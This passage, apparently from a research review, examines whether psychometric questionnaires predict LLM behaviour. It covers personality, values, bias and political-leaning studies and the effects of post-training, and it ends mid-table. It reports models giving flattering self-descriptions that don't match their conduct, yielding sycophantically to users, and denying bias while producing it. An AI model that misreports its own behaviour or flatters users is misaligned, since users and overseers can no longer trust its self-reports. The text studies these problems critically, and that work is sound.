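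A model could recognise every item about power and consistently claim to crave it, so consistent answers aren't necessarily flattering ones. Song and colleagues point out that the questionnaire profiles favour benevolence and agreeableness over power and neuroticism, which is what safety training would encourage. But people also tend to rate benevolence above power, so that order alone proves little.

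Comparing four base models with their post-trained versions gives stronger evidence. After post-training, scores for socially valued traits and values rose in 11 of 12 comparisons on the questionnaires, but in the models' replies they rose in seven and fell in five. Post-training also made answers to the original values questionnaire more consistent, but not answers to the disguised version. Four pairs of models are few, and the Big Five inventory showed no such pattern in consistency. Even so, the results are better explained by models learning how a good assistant describes itself than by models becoming kinder across the board. Questionnaires seem to exaggerate the effects of role-play in a similar way. Telling a model to be, say, an elderly person shifted its questionnaire answers in much the same way as real people's values differ, but not its replies.

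### An ideal in place of the typical case

Models may shade their answers towards the good even when nobody asks about them. Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Value Biases*, asked GPT-4 about everyday quantities such as hours of television or cups of coffee. In separate conversations, they asked for the average, for the ideal, and for the first number that came to mind. They measured how far the first number had moved from the average towards the ideal:

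shift = (average − first number) × sign(average − ideal) / |average − ideal|

The sign is +1 if the average is above the ideal and −1 if it is below. A shift of 0 means the model gave the average, and 1 means it gave the ideal. At temperature 0, GPT-4 put the average at 3.5 hours of television a day and the ideal at 2, and its first number was 2.5. The shift is (3.5 − 2.5)/(3.5 − 2), or two thirds of the way from the average to the ideal.

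In the main run, at temperature 0.8, GPT-4's first number was on the ideal side of the average in 24 of 36 categories, where chance would give 18 (p = 0.033). The published averages give a good reason to doubt this result. In 25 of the 36 categories, the first number averaged between 2 and 4, whatever the question was. It averaged 3.7 for the calories a person eats in a day and 3.35 for the percentage of students who cheat. Most of the categories concern bad habits with an average above 3 and a low ideal, so a respondent that always answered 3 would be on the ideal side in 26 categories, two more than GPT-4.

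A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers invented a hobby called "glubbing" and showed GPT-4 a hundred people's weekly hours, centred on 45, with a grade for each. One version described more glubbing as healthier and graded it higher, and another did the reverse. GPT-4 reported the average accurately in both, but its first number moved significantly towards the better-graded end. A stock answer can't explain that, because the researchers reversed only the grades and the health advice. The effect is probably weaker in ordinary questions, because the prompt used strong wording, close to "The more hours of glubbing, the better".

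*A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs* (Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues, 2025), the final version of the work, describes a model's response as partly descriptive, reflecting what is statistically normal, and partly prescriptive, reflecting an ideal. It reports the same pull toward the ideal in areas such as public health and economic trends. On the project's web page, *A Theory of LLM Sampling*, Sivaprasad (2025) says it is still unclear whether the ideals come from the original training text or from post-training, and that prompts meant to remove the bias remove only part of it.

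This would mean that a model could get a flattering score on a personality test without having any view of itself. A tester could check by having the model fill in the same test for an average person or a rival chatbot. If it rates them nearly as calm and conscientious as itself, the pull towards ideals is a better explanation than self-presentation.

### "Would you", "should I" and "do people"

To test directly for a recommendation default, a tester should give a model the same dilemma as a question about itself, as a request for advice, and as a question about what most people do. Published work comes close to this but leaves out the request for advice.

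The study closest to this question is *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026). In its scenarios, someone witnesses a crime. The culprit ranges from a stranger to a member of the witness's family, and the crime from minor to critical. The researchers asked one of three questions: is it right to report the crime, do people report it, or do you report it? They gave 1,296 prompts to six models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V3.1.

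Every model nearly always answered yes when asked whether reporting was right, with median rates above 90%. The models predicted that people would report much less often, especially when the culprit was close to the witness. For example, OpenAI's o3-mini answered that it was right to report a best friend for burglary but that people don't, out of loyalty. When the question was "Do you report it?", the models' answers were closer to their answers about what was right than to their predictions about people.

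A recommendation default predicts this gap, but we would also expect it from someone with firm principles and a low opinion of other people. The researchers call the gap an inconsistency, but a person can consistently believe that they would do the right thing and that most people fail to.

The wording is also a problem, because the culprit is the friend or parent of "someone" but the question then switches to "you". If the model takes this literally, it has no tie to the culprit and so no conflict of loyalty. Its answer may resemble the moral judgement simply because both are given from an outsider's position.

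Asking whether an action is right is also different from asking what to do. A good friend might agree that it would be right to report your brother and still advise you to talk to him first. Some research covers both advising and acting. According to *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), the benchmark MoReBench includes dilemmas in which a person asks an AI for advice and others in which the AI acts on its own. But if the two groups contain different dilemmas, a difference in the answers could come from the situations described rather than the AI's role.

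The missing experiment would use the same situations throughout, in fresh conversations, with the relationship worded so that "you" is always the person involved. For each situation i, the tester would record how strongly the model favours an action when asked about itself, for advice and about most people, and then fit

selfᵢ = c + a · adviceᵢ + b · peopleᵢ + eᵢ

where c is a constant and e is whatever the other two answers don't explain. A recommendation default predicts that a is close to 1, b is close to 0 and e is mostly noise. If the model describes itself as a typical person, b should be large instead.

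The test needs situations where good advice can differ from the truth about the model, because on most moral dilemmas a principled model and one that only recites advice give the same answers. "Do you take a break when you are tired?" is one, since a model that answers yes can only be repeating advice. "Do you check a figure before you state it?" is another, because the advice is obvious and the tester can observe whether the model follows it. Some questions should have no better answer, such as whether the model starts an explanation with an example or with the general rule. If the model describes its habits correctly on those questions but claims to check every figure when it doesn't, it has some accurate information about itself but doesn't report it when another answer sounds better. People should take the same test, because they flatter themselves too and the comparison would show whether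 the model does it more.

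## Do models behave as their answers say?

A test has predictive validity if its scores predict what respondents do outside it. For example, if a chatbot claims to check every figure before stating it, a tester can give it some figures and see whether it checks them. The tester does not need to decide whether the model has beliefs or a personality, because a score that predicts behaviour is useful whatever it measures.

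Questionnaires predict people's behaviour less well than we might assume, so it would be unfair to hold models to a stricter standard. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives two benchmarks from human research. Broad personality traits rarely correlate above 0.20 with a specific behaviour, while a stated intention to do a specific thing correlates at about 0.47 with doing it. If scores and behaviour both follow a bell curve, someone with an above-average score has a 50% chance of showing the behaviour more than average if the two are uncorrelated, 56% if the correlation is 0.20, and 66% if it is 0.47.

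"Predict" can also mean different things. A buyer might use a score to predict which of two models is more cautious, while a user might use it to predict how one model's behaviour will change when its answers change. Studies disagree partly because some test one kind of prediction and draw conclusions about the other.

### A personality supplied by the prompt

Much of the case for taking the scores seriously rests on *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, a 2023 preprint by Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues that was published in a journal in 2025. They tested 18 models from Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI. A single model gives only one set of scores, too few to calculate a correlation. They therefore turned each model into 1,250 artificial respondents by combining 50 short self-descriptions (such as "I like to remodel homes") with five introductions and five ways of presenting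 the answer scale. Each respondent took two Big Five inventories and 11 other psychological tests.

The two inventories agreed well in the larger post-trained models. The average correlation between their scores for the same trait was 0.90 for GPT-4o and for Google's Flan-PaLM 540B, but 0.05 or less for every base model. The main inventory was the roughly balanced 300-item one that Meyer and colleagues used, so a habit of agreeing can't easily explain the high correlations. The scores also correlated with other tests in the ways they do in people. For example, more agreeable respondents reported less aggression.

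The researchers acknowledge that these results only show one questionnaire predicting another, so they took the largest model in each of four families and assigned it personalities, using 104 adjectives and nine levels of intensity, from extremely low to extremely high on a trait. For each of 2,250 such profiles, the model took the personality test and wrote social media posts. A separate program estimated the writer's personality from the posts. These estimates correlated with the test scores at 0.67 on average, compared with 0.38 in earlier research on people. When Flan-PaLM 540B played someone extremely neurotic, its posts were full of words like "hate", "depressed" and "stressed".

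This is good evidence that prompts can steer a large model, and that the model can keep up an assigned character in two quite different kinds of text. It is much weaker evidence that a test score reveals something about the model, because the same instruction produced both the score and the posts. Similarly, an actor told to play an anxious man can fill in a form and write a letter in character, and the form will predict the letter even though neither describes the actor.

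The size of the correlation fits this explanation. If scores and posts are related only because both follow the prompted level of the trait, then

r(score, posts) = r(score, prompt) × r(posts, prompt).

With correlations of 0.9 and 0.75 on the right-hand side, the result is 0.68, almost exactly what the researchers found. Those two inputs are close to their own figures. For 11 of the 12 models they steered, the scores' average correlation with the prompted level was at least 0.80, and for the posts it ranged from 0.68 to 0.82. The calculation is rough, because they computed these correlations differently and on fewer profiles. A tester could also compare only respondents with the same prompted level and check whether the remaining differences in score still predict differences in the posts.

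The comparison with people also favors the models. The models, unlike the people, were told to be extremely anxious or extremely calm, which spreads their scores over a wider range and so raises the correlations. The experiment provides little evidence about the assistant the public talks to, because the model was given a description of somebody else for every profile.

### The same model from run to run

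Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, tested models without assigning them a personality. They gave 12 post-trained models, from small open ones to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a Big Five inventory and a questionnaire about self-control. They then measured behaviour with text versions of tasks from psychology:

- In a card game, the model decides how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that some carry penalties. Turning over more cards means taking more risk.
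- In an association test, the model pairs names from two social groups with words such as "good" and "bad", which reveals stereotyped associations.
- In a factual quiz, the model states its confidence in an answer and then states it again on review. This gives two measures of honesty: whether its confidence matches its accuracy, and whether the two confidence ratings agree.
- In a conformity test, the model answers a moral dilemma, then sees a user's conflicting opinion and answers again. Changing its answer to match counts as sycophancy.

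Each model completed the full set of tests 27 times, with different system prompts, temperatures and random draws. For each pair of trait and task, the researchers based the expected direction of the relationship on studies of people. In those studies, for example, agreeable people tend to conform more.

About 24% of the links between traits and behaviour were statistically significant, compared with about 5% expected by chance, so the scores had some relation to behaviour. But only 52% of the significant links went in the direction found in people, about what chance would give. Even a tester who knew that a model's agreeableness score was linked to sycophancy couldn't have guessed from the pattern in people whether a high score meant more sycophancy or less.

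Larger models did somewhat better. Across all links, statistically significant or not, the direction matched human research in 64% of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for Alibaba's Qwen3 235B. Only the Qwen result was clearly above chance.

These results are discouraging, but the test was harder to pass than the usual one for people. Human studies compare different people, some of whom are much more agreeable than others. Han and colleagues compared runs of the same model, which differed only in settings such as the temperature. This is like testing whether one person is more easily swayed on days when they rate their agreeableness 4 rather than 3. If a model gives the same rating every time, its ratings can't correlate with its behaviour, even if they are accurate.

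Assigning a personality should solve this problem by creating large differences, so Han and colleagues also tried it. They told models to be agreeable, wording the instruction three ways, and measured how well scores distinguished these runs from ordinary ones. The coefficient was between 3.6 and 4.4 for self-reported agreeableness, but only between −0.05 and 0.32 for sycophancy. Telling models to have strong self-control likewise raised their self-control scores but had no significant effect on the card game.

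These findings are consistent with the social media experiment. A post written by an agreeable character is supposed to sound agreeable, and the model can use the adjectives in the prompt to choose suitable words. It can't apply those adjectives as directly to a decision about a moral dilemma or a twelfth card. Song and colleagues found a similar gap between role-play on questionnaires and replies to ordinary queries. Personality prompts are therefore a reasonable way to change a chatbot's tone, but they don't reliably change its decisions.

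### Asking about one particular behaviour

Broad traits predict single behaviours poorly in people too, so some of the failure may come from asking models about traits. Mostly the same researchers therefore tried more specific questions. They used the theory of planned behaviour, which holds that what people intend to do depends on their attitude to the behaviour, what they think others expect, and how much control they feel they have. They asked, for example, whether the model intends to turn over cards carefully when it makes risky decisions in this card game, whereas a Big Five item asks whether the respondent is generally cautious.

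Kocielnik and colleagues gave 11 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1, these questions and four kinds of task from the earlier study. For each task they wrote two versions of the questionnaire, each about a different policy, such as avoiding losses or seeking gains. In one set-up, the model answered the questionnaire and did the task in the same conversation. In the other, it did the task in a new conversation with the same settings but no record of the questionnaire. Nobody told the models to behave consistently.

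The table shows the average correlations between answers and behaviour within each model. The last column compares behaviour in the two set-ups, and a value of 1 would mean that it varied identically in both.

| Behaviour | Questions about | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Match in behaviour between set-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | Attitude | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
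| Sycophancy | Intention | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Risk in the card game | Intention | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Stereotyped associations | Intention | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

Within one conversation, the average was 0.40 excluding the association test, close to the human benchmark of 0.47. Big Five scores predicted almost nothing under the same conditions. The best trait for each of these three tasks reached only 0.06 or 0.07, and only one of 88 combinations of model, task and trait was significant in the expected direction.

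Including the association test lowers the average to 0.25. The researchers leave it out because it targets automatic associations, which people can't fully control and which intentions aren't supposed to predict. This is a fair reason to report the test separately. Their claim that its negative result is expected from human research is less convincing, because they also report that the correlation between what people say about their biases and how they do on such tests is usually weakly positive, around 0.15 to 0.25, and only occasionally negative.

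Individual models also differ widely from these averages. Within one conversation, the overall correlation was 0.75 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and −0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although the same company made both. A high average is therefore little help to a tester who has to judge one model without knowing whether its answers match its behavior.

### A common cause or priming?

A model's answers and behaviour can agree for two reasons. They may have a common cause. For example, training that made the model wary of risk could affect both what it says about the card game and how it plays. Alternatively, the questionnaire may prime the behaviour. When the game starts, the conversation already contains a page of questions about playing carefully and the model's statement that it intends to, so the model may play carefully because that continues the text.

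Testing a model's quiz answers and behavior in separate conversations helps to distinguish a common cause from priming. A common cause belongs to the model and so remains in a new conversation, while priming depends on earlier text in the same conversation. A correlation between answers and behavior therefore points to a common cause if it persists across separate conversations, and to priming if it disappears.

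For sycophancy, the match between answers and behaviour looks like an effect of priming. The models gave fairly similar answers about it in both set-ups (a correlation of 0.59), but their behaviour changed when the questionnaire was no longer in view. How often they gave way to the other opinion in one set-up was unrelated to how often they did so in the other. In safety testing, a developer who asked a model about flattery and tested it in the same conversation might conclude that its answers were trustworthy, even though users don't usually start a conversation with such a questionnaire.

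Priming could come from the questions or from the model's answers. Kocielnik and colleagues observed that models tend to adopt a policy merely because someone has asked them to evaluate it. A tester could separate the effects of questions and answers by keeping the questions and replacing the model's answers with the opposite ones. If the behaviour follows the planted answers, the model is staying consistent with what it appears to have said, and if the behaviour doesn't change, the questions were enough to prime it.

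Honesty is the best candidate for a common cause, since most of its correlation remained, but the researchers call this provisional. One version of the honesty questionnaire covered matching confidence to accuracy, and the other covered keeping confidence stable. Because these aren't opposites, the researchers couldn't use the contrast between them to rule out a general style of answering, which they could do for the other tasks.

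The strong negative result on the association test may have a simple explanation. One version of the questionnaire was about sorting words without bias, and the other was about sorting them quickly and intuitively. The researchers reversed the sign of the behaviour score to match the policy in each version. Suppose a model always rates its intention to be unbiased at 5 and its intention to be intuitive at 2, and always gives equally stereotyped answers. Its behaviour fits the policy it rated 2 and conflicts with the one it rated 5, so the correlation is negative even though the behaviour never changes. A figure of −0.66 may therefore mean that a model consistently gives high ratings to being unbiased while giving stereotyped answers, rather than that stronger intentions make it more biased.

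Only two of the 11 models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive overall correlation between answers and behaviour in separate conversations. The correlation for Qwen3 235B, the only model whose traits had clearly matched human patterns in the earlier study, fell from 0.72 to −0.14. Giving the models personas made their answers more stable between conversations but didn't restore the link with behaviour in any of the other nine.

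### Questions written for language models

When a questionnaire written for people fails to predict what a chatbot does, one explanation is that its questions cover the wrong behaviour. Chatbots don't go to parties or leave a mess, but they do differ in how often they refuse requests or add disclaimers. On this view, a questionnaire about what chatbots do would predict their behaviour much better.

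Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, built a questionnaire for language models. He wrote 300 items about habits such as excessive refusals, flattery and unrequested extras, and gave each item 30 times to 25 models from 17 developers. They included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most current set of models among these studies. He derived the traits from the answers instead of choosing them in advance, using factor analysis, which looks for groups of items whose scores rise and fall together. He found five traits: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. The 100 items he kept were highly reliable, with Cronbach's alpha at 0.93 or more for each trait.

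To measure behaviour, Contreras wrote 20 ordinary user requests and collected five replies to each from every model. Three language models rated all 2,500 replies on the same five traits, and 151 people rated a sample of 300. The human and model ratings agreed reasonably well, with an average correlation of 0.51, so there were real differences between the tested models for a questionnaire to predict.

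The models' self-descriptions hardly predicted the human ratings. The average correlation was 0.09, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.18. At that correlation, a model that rates itself above average on a trait has about a 53% chance of being rated above average by human readers. The human benchmark of 0.20 is for predicting specific behaviours from broad traits. Prediction should have been easier in Contreras, which averaged over 20 requests.

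| Trait | Self-report and human ratings | Human ratings and model judges |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.53 |

Noise in the ratings can't account for most of this. Unreliable measurement weakens a correlation according to the formula

observed r = true r × √(reliability of test × reliability of ratings).

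The human ratings of verbosity had a reliability of only 0.31, so even self-descriptions that matched the models' verbosity perfectly would correlate with the ratings at only about √0.31 = 0.56. The observed correlation was 0.40, or 71% of that maximum. Guardedness had the most reliable ratings, at 0.62, which puts the maximum at about 0.79, but the observed correlation was −0.14. For example, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, while human raters placed it nearly two standard deviations above average.

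Models that described themselves as wordy didn't write noticeably longer replies (the correlation between their verbosity scores and word counts was 0.12). The items on the verbosity scale are mainly about disclaimers, introductions and offers of further help, which readers may notice more than length.

Contreras took his concepts from what chatbots do, and the gap between answers and behaviour remained. This weakens the reply that only human concepts are at fault. The format could still be at fault, since he kept the usual five-point scale of agreement. He also wrote items that described a scenario and offered four possible actions. These ranked the models in an order unrelated to their ratings on the direct statements about the same habits (an average correlation of −0.07), so the two kinds of item can't both predict how the models behave.

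The sample of 25 models also limits what the study can show. In a sample this size, a single correlation has to reach about 0.40 to be statistically significant. The interval for verbosity runs from −0.18 to 0.70, so the one apparent success could be luck, and Contreras estimates that confirming it would take about 50 models. By the same standard, detecting a correlation of 0.20 would take nearly 200, more than a tester could easily find. The study can therefore rule out a moderate link averaged over the five traits, but not a link for boldness or responsiveness as weak as those found in humans. Nearly half of the models also come from four developers, and models from one company share much of their training. The verbosity trait itself changes considerably when OpenAI's four models are left out.

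The models' descriptions of their own responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with ratings by other language models but only at 0.18 with human ratings. The difference is only just significant (p = 0.04) and needs repeating. If it holds up, a developer who validates a questionnaire by having one model judge another could overestimate how well its results match human readers' ratings.

Kocielnik and colleagues are more hopeful that questionnaires can help people choose between models. They say in an appendix that, across the 11 models they tested, differences in self-report go along with differences in behaviour. Contreras's finding from 25 models fits poorly with this. Both could still be right, because Kocielnik and colleagues asked about the exact task, while Contreras asked about general habits.

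### Prejudice on a form and in a letter

Self-reports are most likely to mislead where one answer is clearly unacceptable. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 models' scores on established tests of sexism, racism and moral values with what the models did in three everyday tasks.

For sexism, each model wrote 48 reference letters, half for a woman called Kelly and half for a man called Joseph. The researchers counted words that earlier research links to gender stereotypes, such as "warm" for women and "brilliant" for men. For racism, the model recommended neighbourhoods in ten American cities to a user who said they were white or Black. The score was how much the neighbourhoods recommended to white and Black users differed on an index of income, employment and similar conditions. For morality, the model gave advice on 227 dilemmas,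 and GPT-4o judged whether the advice favoured a value such as fairness or respect for authority.

Scores on the different tests correlated with each other much as they do in people. For example, models with higher sexism scores tended to have higher racism scores (correlation 0.47). But the test scores had only weak positive or negative correlations with what the models did. The correlations for sexism and racism were negative, so models with lower prejudice scores tended to show more bias in the task. Within model families, larger models tended to score lower on the racism test but give Black users worse recommendations. In people, by contrast, higher scores on the sexism test go with harsher evaluations of female job applicants.

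Jung and colleagues suggest that a blunt statement such as "Women are too easily offended" triggers a model's safety training, while a request for a reference letter doesn't. The same pattern could arise if the model defaults to giving the answer an adviser would recommend, because it would then reject the statement whether or not its letters are biased.

The sample is small here too. With 17 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.48 to be significant by the usual standard, and even the agreement between the sexism and racism tests falls just short. The measures of behaviour also have problems. The list of words stereotypically linked to women includes "her" but not "his", so an ordinary sentence about Kelly's work counts towards the stereotype, while the same sentence about Joseph's doesn't. This inflates one of the five word categories in the sexism score by an amount that depends on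 a model's writing habits. In the housing task, a model might recommend a mostly Black neighbourhood because it predicts that a Black user would feel at home there. That could still harm the user, but it doesn't show that the model blames Black people for their disadvantages, which is what the racism test is about.

These flaws make it unwise to conclude that low prejudice scores are a warning sign. But a developer who wants to know whether a model writes biased letters still has to read the letters rather than rely on the scores.

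None of these five studies compared a political quiz with behaviour. Answers about political opinions might match behaviour better than answers about traits do, since arguing for an opinion is part of holding it. Determining whether a model's political answers stay the same from one conversation to the next requires separate evidence.

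## What does training put into the answers?

An assistant that rejects "the freer the market, the freer the people" learned to do so during training, possibly without anyone at the company considering its views on markets. The leaning could come from the web text used in the first stage of training, or from the examples, ratings and rules used in post-training. Some developers release versions of the same model from before and after post-training, so researchers can compare them to see what changed.

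### How a default can arise by accident

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on example answers. The people who assemble the examples may care only that the answers are helpful, but each answer also has a tone and sometimes a point of view, and the model learns those too.

In *Value Drifts* (2025), Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues trained four base models on two popular collections of examples. WildChat contains real people's conversations with GPT-3.5, and Alpaca contains machine-written tasks. Both are meant to teach a model to follow instructions, not to hold political views. They saved copies of the models during training and asked each copy 550 questions on topics such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o then labelled each free-text reply as support, neutral or oppose.

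In the smallest model, a version of Meta's Llama 3, training on WildChat raised the probability of a neutral reply about immigration by 0.38, and nearly all the change came in the first tenth of the training. Training the same model on Alpaca left neutral replies almost unchanged and raised the probability of supportive ones by 0.15. These shifts matched the training examples, since about 72% of the relevant ones in WildChat were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. A developer who chose between the two collections for a practical reason would also be influencing how the assistant answers a quiz about immigration.

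Alpaca's effect may reflect an encouraging tone more than political views. Models trained on it also became more supportive on other topics, including abortion and action on climate change. An assistant that has learned to be encouraging about whatever comes up will look progressive on those topics, and would presumably look conservative if asked about gun ownership and tax cuts.

Next, the developer collects pairs of replies in which raters have marked one as better, and trains the model to produce replies like the better ones. Raters may prefer a reply because they share its politics. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) adds that they may also choose the one they think their employer expects. But in the two standard collections of ratings that Bhatia and colleagues examined, the paired replies rarely took different positions. They differed mostly in length, tone and style,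 so the ratings provide little signal for changing the model's views.

Ratings can give a model a leaning, but how strongly they do so depends on whether the rated replies disagree and on the training method. Bhatia and colleagues conclude that standard ratings cause minimal or no change in a model's values, but some of their results show larger changes. With one of the collections, supportive replies about climate change became more probable by 0.20 and 0.27 under two of the three training methods they tried, more than Alpaca's 0.15 on immigration. They also wrote 9,453 pairs of replies that took opposite positions. With these pairs, one method strongly amplified a position that the examples had already made common, but only partly reversed an uncommon one. Another method hardly changed anything, because it penalises the model for moving away from its starting point.

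Safety training can have political side effects too. A model trained to reject hostile generalisations about groups will probably also reject quiz items that resemble them, as Jung and colleagues suggested for statements about women.

Finally, developers write rules of conduct. OpenAI publishes its rules as the Model Spec, and Anthropic publishes a constitution for Claude. Suppose such a document tells an assistant not to volunteer opinions on contested political questions, but to speak plainly where the developer considers a matter settled. On a quiz with ten items, the assistant declines eight and answers two, say on racial equality, and the quiz counts both answers as left-wing. The result depends on what the tester does about the refusals:

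- If the tester drops them, all of the assistant's answers are left-wing.
- If the tester scores them as neutral, with −1 for a left-wing answer and +1 for a right-wing one, the average is −0.2.
- If the tester insists on an answer and the assistant picks at random, the average is again about −0.2, but it changes from run to run.

A rule that was meant to keep the assistant out of politics can therefore produce a score at the far left of the scale.

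### Cheerful but never distressed

The largest comparison of models before and after post-training is about how they describe their inner lives. For *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026) built a questionnaire with 48 scored statements. Half are about distress, loss of control and faults ("I tend to be lazy"), and half are about warmth, absorption and a sense of meaning ("Even little things can make me happy"). The researchers based these two scales on how models' answers to older human questionnaires grouped together. The questionnaire isn't a political test, but a few of its statements would fit in one. For example, agreeing that "traditional ways and values remain the best guide for living" lowers the warmth score.

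They theorise that post-training separately gives the model a warm description of itself and discourages it from claiming troubling states. To test this, they gave the questionnaire to 206 open-weight models from 11 organisations, including 82 base models. Of the 206, 183 gave enough usable answers to score, and the sample contained 67 pairs of the same model before and after post-training. On a scale from 0 to 1, the warmth score rose in 62 of the 67 pairs, by 0.20 on average, and the average rose in every organisation. The distress score rose by only 0.04 on average, but the changes in single pairs ranged from −0.39 to +0.41.

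Some of the rise in warmth may come from how Plisiecki and colleagues gave the test. They gave the assistants the items in the usual chat format. Base models can't use that format reliably (in a pilot, only about 5% of one base model's answers were usable), so the researchers gave them a plain prompt and restricted their output to the numbers on the scale. As the researchers acknowledge, the assistants therefore differed from the base models in both training and test format.

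A growing tendency to say yes probably contributed too. After post-training, agreement rose by 0.09 to 0.20 on the various kinds of distress item, and by 0.22 on the reverse-keyed items, which are mostly about calm and self-restraint. By the formula used for Meyer and colleagues' data, the change in bias is the average of the two, so at least 0.15. Only four of the 24 warmth items are reverse-keyed, so an increase in bias of b raises the warmth score by (20b − 4b)/24, or two thirds of b. With b at 0.15, that is about 0.10, half of the observed rise. This estimate is rough and may be too high, since an assistant could also agree with the self-restraint items because they describe good behaviour. The other half of the rise is hard to explain as yes-saying.

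An earlier round of the study, with 41 assistants, compared models' answers about themselves with their answers when told to respond as a typical human. The quarter of models with the lowest distress scores endorsed the distress items at 0.19 as themselves and 0.47 as a simulated human. The quarter with the highest scores endorsed them at 0.54 and 0.58. The researchers selected the first group for its low answers as themselves, which guarantees some gap. Still, those models could evidently produce the human answer but didn't apply it to themselves. If they answer a Big Five inventory the same way, this would lower their Neuroticism scores.

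Software without feelings would be accurate in denying that it gets tense, unlike people, but it should also deny that little things make it happy. A model that rejected all 48 statements would score 0.17 on both scales, because some items are reverse-keyed. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.09 for distress and 0.86 for warmth, which looks more like professional good manners than a consistent view that software has no inner life. GPT-5.4 Pro had the same distress score but only 0.48 for warmth, so a model can score low on distress without scoring as high on warmth as Gemini did.

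Base models already show a weak version of the gap, endorsing distress items slightly more for a typical person than for themselves (by 0.09 on average). Post-training can change the answers a lot. One Qwen model with 35 billion parameters fell from 0.47 to 0.08 on the distress scale, while a similar model from the previous generation rose from 0.35 to 0.42. Since both come from Alibaba, the denial of distress seems to depend on choices that a company makes for each release. Among the assistants, larger models tended to score lower on distress (a correlation of −0.42), which wasn't true of the base models (0.11). The researchers hadn't planned to test this and say it needs confirming on new models.

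For a few models, developers had also released versions from partway through post-training. Scores on the distress scale changed greatly during training on examples, and the later steps made only small adjustments. This agrees with what Bhatia and colleagues found for opinions on social questions.

### Comparing political answers before and after

The political comparisons seem to show a similar pattern at first. Rozado's base models, unlike his assistants, scored near the political centre. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) compared base models with their own post-trained versions in three open-weight families. The base models again scored around zero, and the post-trained versions scored to the left of them in all three.

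But a respondent who answers at random also scores near zero. Rozado included an imaginary respondent that did this, and the base models he tested were mostly indistinguishable from it. When he left out the closing instruction that asks for a choice, 60% of the base models' replies were unusable.

Suppose a share q of a model's answers is effectively random, and random answers average out at the centre. Then

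measured leaning = (1 − q) × real leaning.

Suppose a model's real leaning is −4 on an axis of the Political Compass, both before and after post-training. If 75% of the base model's answers are random, it scores −1. If post-training teaches it to understand the questions, so that only 5% of its answers are random, it scores −3.8. Its measured leaning nearly quadruples, although post-training taught it nothing about politics. Rozado also raises the possibility that the first stage of training leaves a leaning that shows only once the model can answer coherently.

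Rozado points out that a test puts a respondent at the centre either for holding moderate views or for giving an incoherent mix of left-wing and right-wing answers that cancel out. The base models he tested seem to have given such a mix.

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, found a way to get usable answers from base models, though on conflicts between countries rather than domestic politics. In one scenario, a military aircraft from one country enters another's airspace, and the second country shoots it down. They asked which country had acted more justifiably and, separately, which had acted less justifiably, and read the model's probabilities for answers A and B instead of having it write a reply. They also swapped the countries' roles, and kept only the 31 of 79 scenarios in which reversing the question usually reversed the answer. Six of the seven base models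 put at least 99% of their probability on A or B.

Most of the base models were close to neutral on China. In six of the seven families, post-training moved the answers in the direction you would expect from the developer's country or region. That count alone could easily be chance (p = 0.125), but a test that also used the size of the changes was significant (p = 0.032). Three Western models moved against China. Of the four Chinese models, only Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 ended up clearly in favour of it. Qwen also showed the clearest change, from no significant leaning before post-training to favouring China by odds of about 18 to 1 afterwards.

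This is good evidence that post-training changed Qwen's answers, but weaker evidence that the base model had no preference to begin with. A base model can predict that the next token should be A or B while making little use of the question's details, such as who shot down whose aircraft. Bladon and Bent accept that base models may have preferences that their test doesn't bring out. The title of their paper also claims more than the experiment can show. Post-training uses data too, some of it machine-written, and comparing two versions of a model shows when the answers changed but not whether humans were responsible.

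Rozado trained political leanings into models directly. He fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3.5 on about 34,000 pieces of left-leaning text taken from magazines, authors and machine-written answers, and another on about 32,000 right-leaning pieces. A third copy was trained on material meant to reconcile the two sides. On his battery of tests, the first copy moved left, the second moved right, and the third was closer to the centre on average. A small amount of text is therefore enough to place a model almost anywhere on the chart. However, the training included answers to political questions, which is close to training on the test itself, and no commercial developer is known to have done this. The experiment shows only that post-training could cause the usual leaning.

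### One model, stage by stage

The developer of OLMo 3, an open model, has published its training data and versions of the model from several stages of training. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) used these in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* to track the model's political answers through training. They took 239 statements from websites that help European voters choose a party. They gave the model each statement in six wordings, including a negated and a reversed one, with 12 different instructions, and repeated each combination 30 times, which produced 2,160 answers per statement. They grouped the results into eight policy issues, such as the welfare state and migration.

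The base model of OLMo 3 already leaned the same way as the final model, for example towards more environmental protection and a larger welfare state. Its leaning was weaker, and on two of the eight issues it wasn't statistically significant. This seems to contradict the studies in which base models had no leaning. The number of answers may explain the difference, since random variation can hide a weak leaning in a quiz taken ten times but mostly averages out over thousands of answers.

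Ceron and colleagues also had language models classify samples of the training text as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. The last column of the table shows how closely the positions in the text matched the model's positions across the eight issues, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Training stage | Left-leaning texts | Right-leaning texts | Left-to-right ratio | Correlation with the model's answers |
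|---|---|---|---|---|
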